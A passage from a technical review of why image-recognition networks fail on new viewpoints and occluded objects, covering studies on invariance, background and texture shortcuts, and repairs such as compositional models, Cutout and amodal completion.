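Madan and colleagues looked for the cause in individual neurons. To recognise a car from a new side, a network needs neurons that respond to that car and not to others (selectivity), and that respond about equally from every direction (invariance). For a neuron k that responds most to car i, the two scores are

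S = (â − ā) / (â + ā) and I = 1 − (max_j a_ij − min_j a_ij).

Here a_ij is the neuron's average response to car i from direction j, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average of a_ij over all directions is â, and ā is the average response to the other cars. The overall score is √(S · I). Suppose a neuron's responses to one car range from 0.8 to 1.0 and average 0.9, and its responses to the other cars average 0.3. Then S = 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, I = 0.8, and the overall score is about 0.63.

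These scores rose with accuracy on unseen combinations and were higher in the separate networks. A network that must also identify the viewpoint has to keep some information that changes as the car turns, which may leave fewer neurons that respond the same way from every viewpoint. The evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and invariance in single neurons may not be the only way to generalise.

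The task was also fairly easy. With the most varied training, each category lacked only one of five or six viewpoints, and the network had usually seen that category from viewpoints on both sides of the missing one. The objects were rigid, and the researchers didn't test new patterns of occlusion.

### Which new orientations benefit

In a harder test, described in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell apart 50 three-dimensional models of aeroplanes. Between 10 and 40 of the models appeared in every orientation. The rest appeared only in a narrow set, such as a full turn about one axis but at most roughly 6 and 14 degrees about the other two. The researchers then tested the partially seen aeroplanes in all other orientations, where guessing would be right 2% of the time, and broke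 down the results by orientation.

The more aeroplanes the network had seen in every orientation, the better it recognised new orientations of aeroplanes it had seen in only some. The training set always had 200,000 pictures, so the gain came from variety rather than quantity. The gain also occurred when the objects seen in every orientation were aeroplanes and those seen in only some were figures made of cubes.

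But nearly all of the gain was in orientations that looked like a familiar view rotated within the picture plane. The networks also did fairly well after small rotations in any direction, and sometimes when the outline was similar, as with an aeroplane seen from the front and from behind. In the remaining orientations, accuracy was at or below chance. The pattern held for convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a network with recurrent connections, and pretraining on ImageNet made little difference.

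To describe the pattern, Cooper and colleagues scored how close each new orientation θ was to the familiar ones:

A(θ) = max(1 − φ/π) and E(θ) = max |c · e|.

Here φ is the angle of the turn from a familiar orientation to θ, e is the axis of that turn, c is the direction of the camera, and the maximum is over all familiar orientations. With only one familiar orientation, a 45-degree turn about the line of sight gives A = 0.75 and E = 1, and keeps the same surfaces in view. The same turn about a vertical axis also gives A = 0.75, but it gives E = 0 and changes which surfaces are in view.

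A combination of these scores and similar ones for the outline correlated above 0.8 with the networks' accuracy in every experiment. The researchers chose the combination's 12 adjustable numbers to maximise this correlation, so a few simple rules can describe the pattern, but the result doesn't show that they could have predicted it in advance. As the number of fully seen objects grew, E became a better predictor and A a worse one.

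Cooper and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to other objects because they share parts. A neuron that has learned to respond to a tail fin at many angles on 40 aeroplanes may respond the same way to another aeroplane's fin. Consistent with this, neurons were about equally invariant for fully and partially seen aeroplanes, with most pairs of scores within roughly 0.1 of each other. This evidence is again correlational, and the networks were fairly small.

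### Why turns in depth may be harder

The networks recognised the fully seen aeroplanes almost perfectly in the difficult orientations, so the aeroplanes were still distinguishable there. Cooper and colleagues speculate that self-occlusion causes the difficulty, since only a turn in depth hides parts of the aeroplane that were visible before.

Recent work on a different kind of input, point clouds, fits this idea. A point cloud is a list of three-dimensional positions on an object's surface, and turning it in any direction hides none of its points. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on point clouds in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*. The transformers learned to ignore rotation from a modest number of rotated copies, and this ability carried over to larger rotations than those in training.

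They could do so because self-attention compares points by a weighted product of their coordinates. In the simplest case this is a dot product, x_i · x_j, which doesn't change when the whole object rotates. Photographs don't contain such coordinates, so the result doesn't show that a transformer could do the same with pictures. Every class also appeared in rotated form during training, so the experiment didn't test whether fully seen classes help with partially seen ones. Even in this experiment, rotations combined with shifts were harder to learn than either alone, so the problem with combinations also appeared on a small scale.

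The design of the experiments with partially seen objects may also contribute to the failures. In Cooper and colleagues' training data, only the fully seen aeroplane models appeared in the difficult orientations. A network could reduce its training error by ruling out the partially seen models whenever it detected such an orientation, which would explain accuracy below chance. The same could have happened in the digit experiment, since its training data contained no upright 5s. These tests may therefore understate what networks can carry over from one object to another. But ruling out models in this way can't explain why rotations within the picture plane were easier, because the partially seen aeroplanes were also missing from many of those orientations.

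### Where theory and experiment agree and clash

The kernel theory and the training experiments both indicate that variety matters and that improvement is gradual, and they are also consistent on shifted images. Madan and colleagues trained networks on digits in nine positions and found that a ResNet recognised digits in unseen positions only if it kept its final averaging step. Without that step, accuracy fell to the baseline. Perin and Deny's theory predicts this, because averaging over the image makes the shifted pictures equivalent.

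The findings conflict most clearly on rotation within the picture plane. Perin and Deny conclude that standard networks have no mechanism for transferring what they learn about this rotation from classes seen at every rotation to classes seen at only some, but Cooper and colleagues found such transfer for this kind of rotation. Madan and colleagues' result with increasingly distant viewpoints is also hard to reconcile with a method that relies on near neighbours.

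One possible explanation is that the networks in these experiments changed their features during training. In kernel regression, training doesn't change the similarity between two views of an aeroplane, however many other aeroplanes the training data contain. But if a network's neurons learn to respond to tail fins at every angle, its representations of two views of any aeroplane with a tail fin become more alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary networks that Perin and Deny trained on digits could also change their features. Aeroplanes may share more parts with one another than a 5 shares with other digits.

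The results may also conflict less than the conclusions do. Cooper and colleagues counted accuracy well above 2% as successful transfer, while Perin and Deny counted accuracy well below the level reached on familiar poses as failure. A network with 40% accuracy would fit both descriptions.

Repeating the digit experiment with two, then five, then nine fully seen digits would directly test whether networks apply what they learn about rotation from one digit to another. In Perin and Deny's multi-class theory, a prediction is correct only if the right digit scores higher than every other digit, so adding digits can only make the missing pose harder to classify. If accuracy on that pose rose instead, the networks would have to be transferring what they had learned about rotation.

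## Whether shortcut learning explains the failures

If shortcut learning explains these failures, a network labels an object partly by cues that usually accompany it in photographs, and it errs when an occluder or a new viewpoint changes which cues appear with the object. A cue can lie outside the object, like the grass under a cow, or belong to the object, like its texture or its outline from the usual angle. Evidence for this explanation has to show that changing one such cue, and as little else as possible, changes the label.

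### How context can mislead a sound reasoner

Take the monkey behind the guitar, with invented numbers. Suppose the visible parts of the animal are five times as likely to look that way if it is a monkey as if it is a person. Suppose also that guitars appear with people 200 times as often as with monkeys. If the animal's appearance doesn't depend on the guitar, Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios:

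odds of person to monkey = 200 × (1/5) = 40.

The odds are 40 to 1 in favor of "person", so among ordinary photographs with these frequencies, that answer would be right about 98% of the time.

If a researcher pastes guitars over monkeys and people equally often, the 200 becomes 1 and the odds favor monkey by 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. The reasoning is the same, but the frequencies learned from ordinary photographs no longer apply.

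Stronger evidence from the animal itself would also change the answer. If the visible parts favoured monkey by 10,000 to 1, as a clear view of the face might, the odds would be 50 to 1 for monkey despite the guitar. So sensible guessing doesn't explain why a network labels a clearly visible monkey a person. The network has either extracted too little from the face or given the guitar too much weight. It could overweight the guitar by counting the strings and body as two independent clues, which would raise the odds of person from 40 to 1 to 200 × 200 / 5 = 8,000 to 1.

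Li and colleagues describe the errors of vision-language models in similar terms. They say that when the object's own region provides weak evidence, the model bases its answer on what the scene makes likely. They add that grading answers only as right or wrong during training rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty.

### Good inference from a biased sample

Using context often helps recognition. Merlo and colleagues found that a related scene made vision-language models more resistant to noise covering the object. In their review of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues note that people also react faster to objects in expected surroundings, although missing surroundings impair people much less than networks.

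Whether the habit is an error depends on where people use the network. The same review describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, this helped its predictions at those hospitals, but it was useless at new ones, where the program did surprisingly badly.

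Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, raises a related question about whether predictive patterns that people can't see are real properties of objects or artifacts. Artifacts, like lens flares, can help prediction without telling us much about the thing photographed. The distinction is also useful for visible cues. Cows spend their time on grass, so a network that relies on grass will be right on most farms. Bicycles appear in profile because photographers like that view, but a camera mounted on a ceiling will usually show them from above.

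### Animals in unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when an animal sets them off. No photographer chooses the view, and the background at each site stays nearly constant. They trained Inception-v3 on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at the same sites and from nine new sites in the same region.

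| Pictures | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Each site had its own mix of species, so recognising the site could help a network identify the animal, just as recognising the hospital helped the pneumonia program. Cropping removed most of the scenery and halved the gap between familiar and new sites, from 22 points to 11. But the error at new sites was still more than twice the error at familiar ones. Some background remains inside the crop, and the sites also differed in lighting, camera type and probably viewing angle. The experiment therefore shows that the networks had learned something specific to the sites, but not how much of it was scenery.

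### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, controlled the background more tightly. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The background came either from a photograph of the same class or from one of a random class. Both versions involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference between them measures the effect of a mismatched background. For ResNet-50, the accuracies were:

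| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The mismatch lowered accuracy by 6 points in the first case and 14 in the second. Across all the networks tested, the drop was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced the effect. For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, moving the object to another background of the same class lowered accuracy by 14 points, more than twice as much as the mismatch. Comparing edited pictures only with the originals therefore overstates the effect of context.

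Networks can also classify some photographs from the background alone. Those trained only on backgrounds labelled 40% to 50% of the photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network give the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure from a search through many backgrounds, so it is compatible with the much smaller average effect.

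To test why networks rely on backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues trained one on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label. This network was 17 percentage points more accurate on pictures with mismatched backgrounds than one trained on the original pictures, and it performed poorly when shown backgrounds alone. Since only the training pictures differed, this is good evidence that networks rely on backgrounds because backgrounds predict labels in their training data.

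### How much context matters in newer tests

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the choice between matching and mismatching with a scale. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike to the network tend to have similar lists. If u_i and u_j are the lists for two classes, the distance between them is

D = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| |u_j|).

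The researchers averaged this distance, after rescaling, over ten classifiers. They then pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly distant classes and tested 35 networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP. All 35 became less accurate as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 percentage points from the nearest backgrounds to the farthest. Distances based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves, so the result concerns backgrounds that are unrelated by the classifiers' measure, which may not be the ones a person would find odd. The pattern reversed for a minority of backgrounds, more often indoor or urban ones than natural ones.

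The average hides large differences between objects. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared each result with the same objects on plain grey. These are some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over 20 classifiers:

| Object | Sky | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
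| Aeroplane | −5.5 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Changing the background barely affected accuracy on dogs, perhaps because ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog in all sorts of settings. To test whether other classifiers showed the same pattern, Li used the original ones to choose the hardest background for each object, with no background used twice. On new photographs, 14 other classifiers averaged 43.7% accuracy with these pairings and 50.3% with random ones. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the difference.

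Well-suited backgrounds hardly improved recognition over plain grey in Li's test, and an aeroplane in the sky did slightly worse than one on grey. This fits poorly with the idea that networks need an object's usual surroundings to recognise it, and better with the idea that the wrong surroundings interfere. However, Bersch and colleagues found that objects on plain backgrounds scored 12 to 16 points below the original photographs. Cutting the objects out may account for part of that loss, as it probably did in the study by Xiao and colleagues.

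Bersch and colleagues also examined how the errors arise inside a vision transformer. In some cases, many patches still supported the right label, but the final label followed the background. A simple procedure that reconsidered the evidence from the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop it. In most of the extra errors on distant backgrounds, however, few patches supported the right label at all. If context acted only as a prior that outweighed the evidence for the object, that evidence should have survived in the patches. But self-attention has already mixed the patches by the last layer, so the evidence may have been present earlier and then faded.

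Vision-language models rely on context too. In *ORIC*, Li and colleagues asked them about unexpected objects in COCO photographs and compared the results by object size. Qwen3-VL-8B, which was not used to choose the questions, found 96% of large objects in an ordinary test and 85% in *ORIC*. For small objects, the figures were 80% and 70%. Li and colleagues conclude that the drop comes mainly from the mismatch between object and scene, not from size. But the objects in the two tests may differ in other ways, such as how much of them is hidden.

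*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and used edited or generated images to identify 124 kinds of misleading link. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. Because the questions came from GPT-4o's errors, this figure does not estimate everyday accuracy. Extra training on such examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, so the models were evidently already detecting most of the information they needed but giving it too little weight.

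Two further studies trace these shortcuts to objects that appear together in training data. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that railway tracks make CLIP more likely to label an image "train". *Causal-HalBench* (2025) edits images to separate objects that usually appear together, and attributes vision-language models' false reports of objects to the same kind of association. None of these tests includes a vision-language model released in 2026, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is unknown.

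### Texture against shape

The best-known evidence that networks use an object's texture as a shortcut comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks chose among 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

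The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for telling classes apart. The network's share of shape answers rose to 81%. As with the random backgrounds, changing the training pictures changed the cue the network relied on.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the first result. It points out that the repainting spread the texture across the background as well as the object, so each picture contained far more texture than shape. The supposed textures also contained pieces of outline, and people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

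Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts. Twenty people and a range of networks labelled 800 photographs under these conditions. They kept the following shares of their original accuracy:

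| Observer | Texture smoothed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Shuffling would hardly affect a network that relied only on texture, so the basic ResNet-50 must have used shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape, such as the contours of parts. But the treatments were not equally strong: by the study's own measures, a filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Removing 80% of each might have given a different ranking. The basic ResNet-50 also still depended on texture more than people did, losing 20% of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture, compared with 2% for people.

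Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found another weakness in the conflict images. When convolutional networks could output any of their labels, the label matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Most answers matched neither, and the original score ignores those. Kim and colleagues made separate shape pictures and texture pictures that people could recognise easily, and measured how high each network ranked the right label. On a scale where 0.5 means equal use of both cues, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images. They picked classes with a distinctive shape or texture, so this shows that the network can use either cue when it is clear, but it is weaker evidence about which cue decides the label of an ordinary photograph.

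The claim that convolutional networks inherently classify by texture is wrong, or at least much too strong. Older networks did depend more than people on texture and small details, but training could change this. In the test by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP tolerated every change to the images about as well as people did.

### Why context and texture can't explain everything

Ollikka and colleagues found that networks misclassify rotated objects even on blank backgrounds, so context can't be the whole cause. Texture doesn't explain these errors well either, because turning an object usually leaves much of its texture in view. An elephant has the same skin at the back as at the side, so a network that relied purely on texture should recognize a turned elephant fairly well but struggle with one painted in stripes.

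Reliance on local shape is a better candidate, since rotating an object in depth changes the contours of its parts and how they fit together. It would also explain why hiding one distinctive part, such as a dog's face, can change the label while hiding a larger but less distinctive area does not. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested how well 86 networks use the arrangement of parts, using pictures that arrange the same pieces into different objects. Neither a network's ImageNet accuracy nor its bias toward shape over texture fully predicted its score. A network can therefore rely more on shape than texture and still make little use of how the parts fit together.

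A different explanation is that the training images lack some views. A network that has never seen a truck from below may fail to recognize one from that angle, whatever cues it uses. Abbas and Deny's results fit this explanation, since the networks trained on very large collections generally lost less accuracy on unusual poses. But a larger collection also contains more backgrounds and textures, so the improvement doesn't show that the additional views caused it.

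Missing views can't fully explain the failures, because people haven't seen every object from every side either. The network must also fail to apply what it has learned about how other objects look when turned. Perin and Deny derived such a failure for simple networks from kernel theory, and Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues observed something similar in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022). They trained networks on 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters, with 4,828 examples in the largest class and five in the smallest, and rotated every example by a random angle. The networks learned to ignore rotation for the large classes but much less so for the small ones.

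Showing the small classes more often during training helped only partly, because it repeated the same few rotated pictures. When Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only the number of altered copies, the pattern remained. Performance on each class depended on how many variations of that class the network had seen.

Varying the brightness of the background instead of the angle gave the same result. This suggests that context reliance may be another consequence of poor transfer between classes. A network that learns to ignore the background separately for each class could be indifferent to the scenery behind dogs and still depend on the sky behind aeroplanes, as in Li's results. Nobody has tested this directly, and handwritten characters are very different from photographs.

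Networks can transfer some of what they learn about orientation from one object to another. Cooper and colleagues found that training networks on some aeroplanes in every orientation helped them recognise others in new orientations, mostly when these were familiar views rotated within the picture.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors if it is the only cause:

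| Sole cause | Turned object on a blank background | Upright object with an unfamiliar surface | New view, after training on many other objects from every side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Right | Right | Right, if the background is blank |
| Texture | Mostly right | Wrong | Mostly right |
| Missing views, with transfer between objects | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Missing views, without transfer | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

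Reliance on local shape is hard to distinguish from a lack of training views, because either could make a network fail on new views. To tell them apart, a researcher could train a network on every object from every side, then test it on images with the objects' parts shuffled. If the network still gave the same labels, it would be relying on individual parts rather than their arrangement, and missing views could not explain why.

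The wrong labels are also evidence of the cause. If a network relies on context, its wrong labels should suit the scene, and if it relies on texture, they should name things with a similar surface. If the view was missing from the training data, the label should name something whose usual view looks like the object's unusual one, as when networks labeled a stretcher a matchstick.

For occlusion, the most useful test would replace the guitar in the monkey composites with a grey patch of the same outline, a control the composites lacked. The zebra-striped boxes that Kassaw and colleagues used are similar, but stripes don't usually appear with the hidden object, so they don't isolate the effect of context either.

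Several causes probably act together, and the odds calculation shows how they could combine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an upright object provides evidence of 10,000 to 1 for the right label, a turned one provides 5 to 1, and a misleading background favours a wrong label by 200 to 1. The model would label the upright object correctly on any background. For the turned object, it would favour the right label by 5 to 1 on grey but the wrong label by 40 to 1 on the misleading background. Testing the same objects upright and turned, on fitting, grey and misleading backgrounds, would show whether this happens. If the missing view were the only problem, the model would mislabel the turned object equally often on all three.

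## Attempts to repair the failures

A repair can improve a network and also test an explanation of why it fails. If networks fail because a hidden part counts against the right label, removing that penalty should help, whereas adding views to the training photographs should help if the failures occur because those views are missing. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also matters, because a repair that lowers it may do more harm than good.

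### Ignoring the votes against a hidden part

When a bush hides a car's wheel, a detector may treat the missing wheel as evidence that there is no car. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues designed compositional voting, which finds parts of vehicles, such as headlights and side windows.

They took features from a middle layer of VGG-16 and grouped similar ones into clusters. Cars alone produced about 200 clusters, most of which responded to a few similar-looking parts. To find a part, the program collects votes from 45 clusters. Each vote depends on how much more typical the cluster's response is when the part is present than when it is absent, and on whether the cluster is in the right position relative to the part. A wheel can therefore vote for a window some distance away. The score for a location is

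score = Σ max(0, vote).

Suppose five clusters vote on whether there is a window at some location, and their votes are +2, +1.5, +1, −3 and −4. The last two are negative because something covers the places where those clusters usually respond. The sum is −2.5, so the program would reject the window. Setting the negative votes to zero raises the score to 4.5.

To test this, Wang and colleagues pasted two to four unrelated objects over photographs of six kinds of vehicle. They compared voting with Faster R-CNN, which they had trained to detect each part as if it were an object. Neither method had trained on covered vehicles. The mean average precision was:

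| Share of the vehicle hidden | Faster R-CNN | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| 20–40% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| 40–60% | 26.2% | 28.6% |
| 60–80% | 18.0% | 20.1% |

Voting was 2.4 points worse on uncovered vehicles and 2 to 3 points better on covered ones. The lower score on uncovered vehicles seems to come mainly from having to estimate the vehicle's size, because voting scored 59.8% on them when the researchers supplied the size.

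The change in the lead fits the idea that hidden parts were causing correct detections to be rejected. But this can't be the main problem, because voting still lost more than 60% of its precision under the heaviest occlusion. Its average lead at that level also depends on bicycles, where it scored 54.3% against 37.4% for Faster R-CNN. Without bicycles, Faster R-CNN would have led by about one percentage point. Faster R-CNN was also better on buses and aeroplanes at every level of occlusion.

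Setting every negative vote to zero also discards good evidence. If the image clearly shows open sky where a window should be, that is a sound reason to reject the window. A better rule would ignore a missing part only when something appears to be covering it.

### Adding a model of the occluder

Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, built such a rule into a network. Their CompositionalNet keeps the convolutional layers of VGG-16 but replaces the final layers with a model of the features that each class should produce at each position. A separate occluder model describes the features of random photographs that contain none of the classes. At every position, the network uses whichever model fits better. In logarithms, the score for a class is

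s = Σ_p max(E_p, O_p),

where E_p measures how well the class explains the features at position p, and O_p measures how well an occluder explains them. Each class has four versions, which roughly correspond to different viewpoints, and the best-fitting version counts.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a car is visible at two positions and hidden at two others:

| Model | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 (hidden) | Position 4 (hidden) | Sum without occluder model | Sum with occluder model |
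|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −1 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −20 | −10 |
| Bus | −3 | −3 | −5 | −5 | −16 | −14 |
| Occluder | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | | |

Without the occluder model, the label would be "bus", because the occluder looks slightly more like part of a bus than part of a car. The occluder model makes the hidden positions count equally for both classes, so the label depends on the visible positions, which favour "car".

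Kortylewski and colleagues tested the network on vehicles cropped from COCO photographs with real occlusion. They also trained versions of it and of VGG-16 with artificial occluders, either blank squares or a mixture of pasted objects and patterned boxes:

| Network and training | None hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, uncovered vehicles | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
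| VGG-16, blank squares | 99.3% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16, pasted occluders | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| CompositionalNet, uncovered vehicles | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| CompositionalNet, blank squares | 99.4% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 86.3% |
| CompositionalNet, pasted occluders | 99.4% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 90.4% |

When both networks had trained only on uncovered vehicles, CompositionalNet was 23 percentage points more accurate under the heaviest occlusion and no less accurate on uncovered vehicles. The heaviest level had only 73 pictures, so the 23-point lead amounts to 17 pictures. The 12-point lead at the next-heaviest level is firmer evidence because that level had 306 pictures.

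CompositionalNet's benefit may not extend far beyond vehicles. It came last in the test by Kassaw and colleagues, both with and without natural occlusion, so it can be much less accurate than other models on ordinary pictures when the classes are more varied.

A follow-up with the same main title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), found that naming an object works best with features that stay the same when something covers it, but locating the occluder requires features that change. Networks that combined both approaches were the most robust.

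### Training on covered and mixed pictures

Cutout is the simplest way to train a network for occlusion. It blanks out a random square of each training picture and leaves the label unchanged, so the network has to learn from the rest. CutMix fills the gap with a piece of another training picture and divides the label in proportion to the area. If a piece of a guitar photograph covers 30% of a monkey photograph, the label becomes 0.7 monkey and 0.3 guitar. Because the pairs are random, CutMix should also weaken the network's association between an object and the things that usually appear with it, although a random rectangle rarely contains a whole object with a clean outline.

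Kortylewski and colleagues tested Cutout, which covers parts of training images with blank squares. It raised VGG-16's accuracy under the heaviest occlusion from 63% to 75%. Pasting artificial occluders onto the training images raised it to 81%, without reducing accuracy on uncovered vehicles. The test occluders were real, so the network had learned something more general than how to ignore particular pasted objects.

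These results also show that missing pixels caused at most a quarter of VGG-16's original loss on heavily covered vehicles. After ordinary training, VGG-16 lost 36 points between uncovered and heavily covered vehicles, but it lost only 18 or 19 after training with pasted occluders. The CompositionalNet trained the same way lost 9. The same pixels were missing each time, so the rest of the original loss came from how VGG-16 used the visible part of the picture and the occluder. Cutout added nothing to CompositionalNet, perhaps because both address the same weakness.

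Training on pictures with random patches covered may help less when most of the object is hidden. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) describes a network that was trained this way and estimates an object's pose. It was the best of the methods compared when 20–40% of the object was hidden and close to the best at 40–60%, but it fell behind at 60–80%. The methods also differed in image resolution and training data, so the covering may not explain this pattern.

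### Greying out the occluder

In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) placed irregular patches of plain grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble over photographs of 196 kinds of car to separate the effect of the missing pixels from that of the occluder's own features. Vegetation and rubble reduced accuracy more than grey did, which shows that the occluder's appearance also has an effect. This comparison resembles the grey-patch control that the guitar composites lacked, except that leaves and rubble don't suggest a particular wrong label the way a guitar does.

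Their repair therefore turns every occluder grey. It works as follows:

1. A program compares the features of each small patch with those from a set of clean reference photographs, one per kind of car. A patch unlike any of them gets a high anomaly score.
2. Otsu's method, a standard way to split an image into two groups of pixels, chooses a threshold for these scores. If the groups contain shares w₀ and w₁ of the pixels and have average scores μ₀ and μ₁, it picks the threshold that maximises w₀ · w₁ · (μ₀ − μ₁)².
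3. The program paints every pixel above the threshold grey.
4. The average anomaly score serves as an estimate of how much of the picture is covered. The program uses it to choose among several versions of the classifier, each trained with grey patches up to a different maximum coverage.

The last step is useful because no single version of the classifier was best at every level of coverage. A version trained with up to 60% coverage, for example, tends to do best on pictures with about 60% coverage.

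Gijzen and colleagues measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. OASIC scored 18.5 points higher than a classifier trained on cars behind vegetation, and 23.7 points higher than one trained only on uncovered cars. All the occluders were artificial, and OASIC had clean reference photographs of every kind of car it might be shown.

The greying becomes less reliable as more of the picture is covered. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the anomaly scores' ability to separate vegetation from the rest of the picture fell from 95.6 at 20% coverage to 66.8 at 80%. For rubble, it fell from 94.4 to 58.4.

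The area under the curve combines all levels of coverage, so the gains of 18.5 and 23.7 points don't show whether accuracy fell on uncovered cars. There is reason to expect that it did, because Otsu's method always divides the pixels into two groups and will paint some of the picture grey even when nothing covers the car.

### Filling in the hidden part

Amodal completion tries to draw the part of an object that the occluder hides. Yun and Yang (2026) combined an image generator with vision-language models in *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion*. Their program receives a photograph and an outline of the object's visible part, and finds the things in front of the object. A small vision-language model then names the object and judges whether much of it is missing. If so, GPT-4o proposes three possible sizes for the whole object and describes the hidden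 part. The image generator tries the smallest size first and moves to the next size if the drawn object touches the edge of the permitted area.

To test recognition, Yun and Yang placed each object on a white background and had CLIP choose among 80 COCO categories. Their completion method raised accuracy from 34.0% to 45.1% for objects whose visible part was in one piece, and from 21.1% to 40.0% for objects that the occluder split into several pieces. Three earlier completion methods reached 40.5% to 44.7% on the first group and 27.8% to 34.5% on the second.

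These gains probably overstate how much completion itself helps recognition. The image generator's prompt includes the object's name, so if a vision-language model has already recognised a bicycle, the generator can draw a clearer bicycle for CLIP to label. The comparison without completion also used fragments cut out and placed on a white background, not the original photograph. Tang and colleagues found that people recognise fragments better when they can see the occluder, and the same might be true of CLIP.

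Completion can also introduce the errors it is meant to correct. GPT-4o sometimes described things that were not in the photograph but suited the scene, such as a microphone in a woman's hand. If it described a monkey's body behind a guitar as a person's, the generator would paint over the remaining evidence of the monkey.

Filling in hidden parts can make recognition worse on ordinary pictures, as a study of ear recognition shows most clearly. In *Diffusion for De-Occlusion*, Arun, Bowyer and Flynn (2026) removed earrings and earphones from photographs, filled in the ear behind them and tested 12 transformers on four collections. Completion improved the scores of 11 of the 12 networks on one collection but lowered all 12 on another. It also lowered 11 of 12 scores on a collection in which 91% of the photographs showed no accessories. One network's score on that collection fell from 0.98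 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The program is supposed to leave a bare ear unchanged, and the researchers attribute some of the failures to artefacts at the edges of the pictures and errors in locating accessories.

Inpainting, which fills in the hidden parts of an image, had only a small advantage over training on occluded images in a direct comparison. *Utilizing Inpainting for Keypoint Detection for Vision-Based Control of Robotic Manipulators* (2026) tested both methods for locating points on a partly hidden robot arm in five video sequences. Inpainting had an error of 2.82 pixels, compared with 3.38 for a detector trained on occluded images, but that detector had slightly fewer errors above 10 pixels. A detector trained only on unoccluded images was the most accurate on the points it found, with an error of 1.48 pixels, but it found only 73% of all the points.

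### Recovering the hidden part from video

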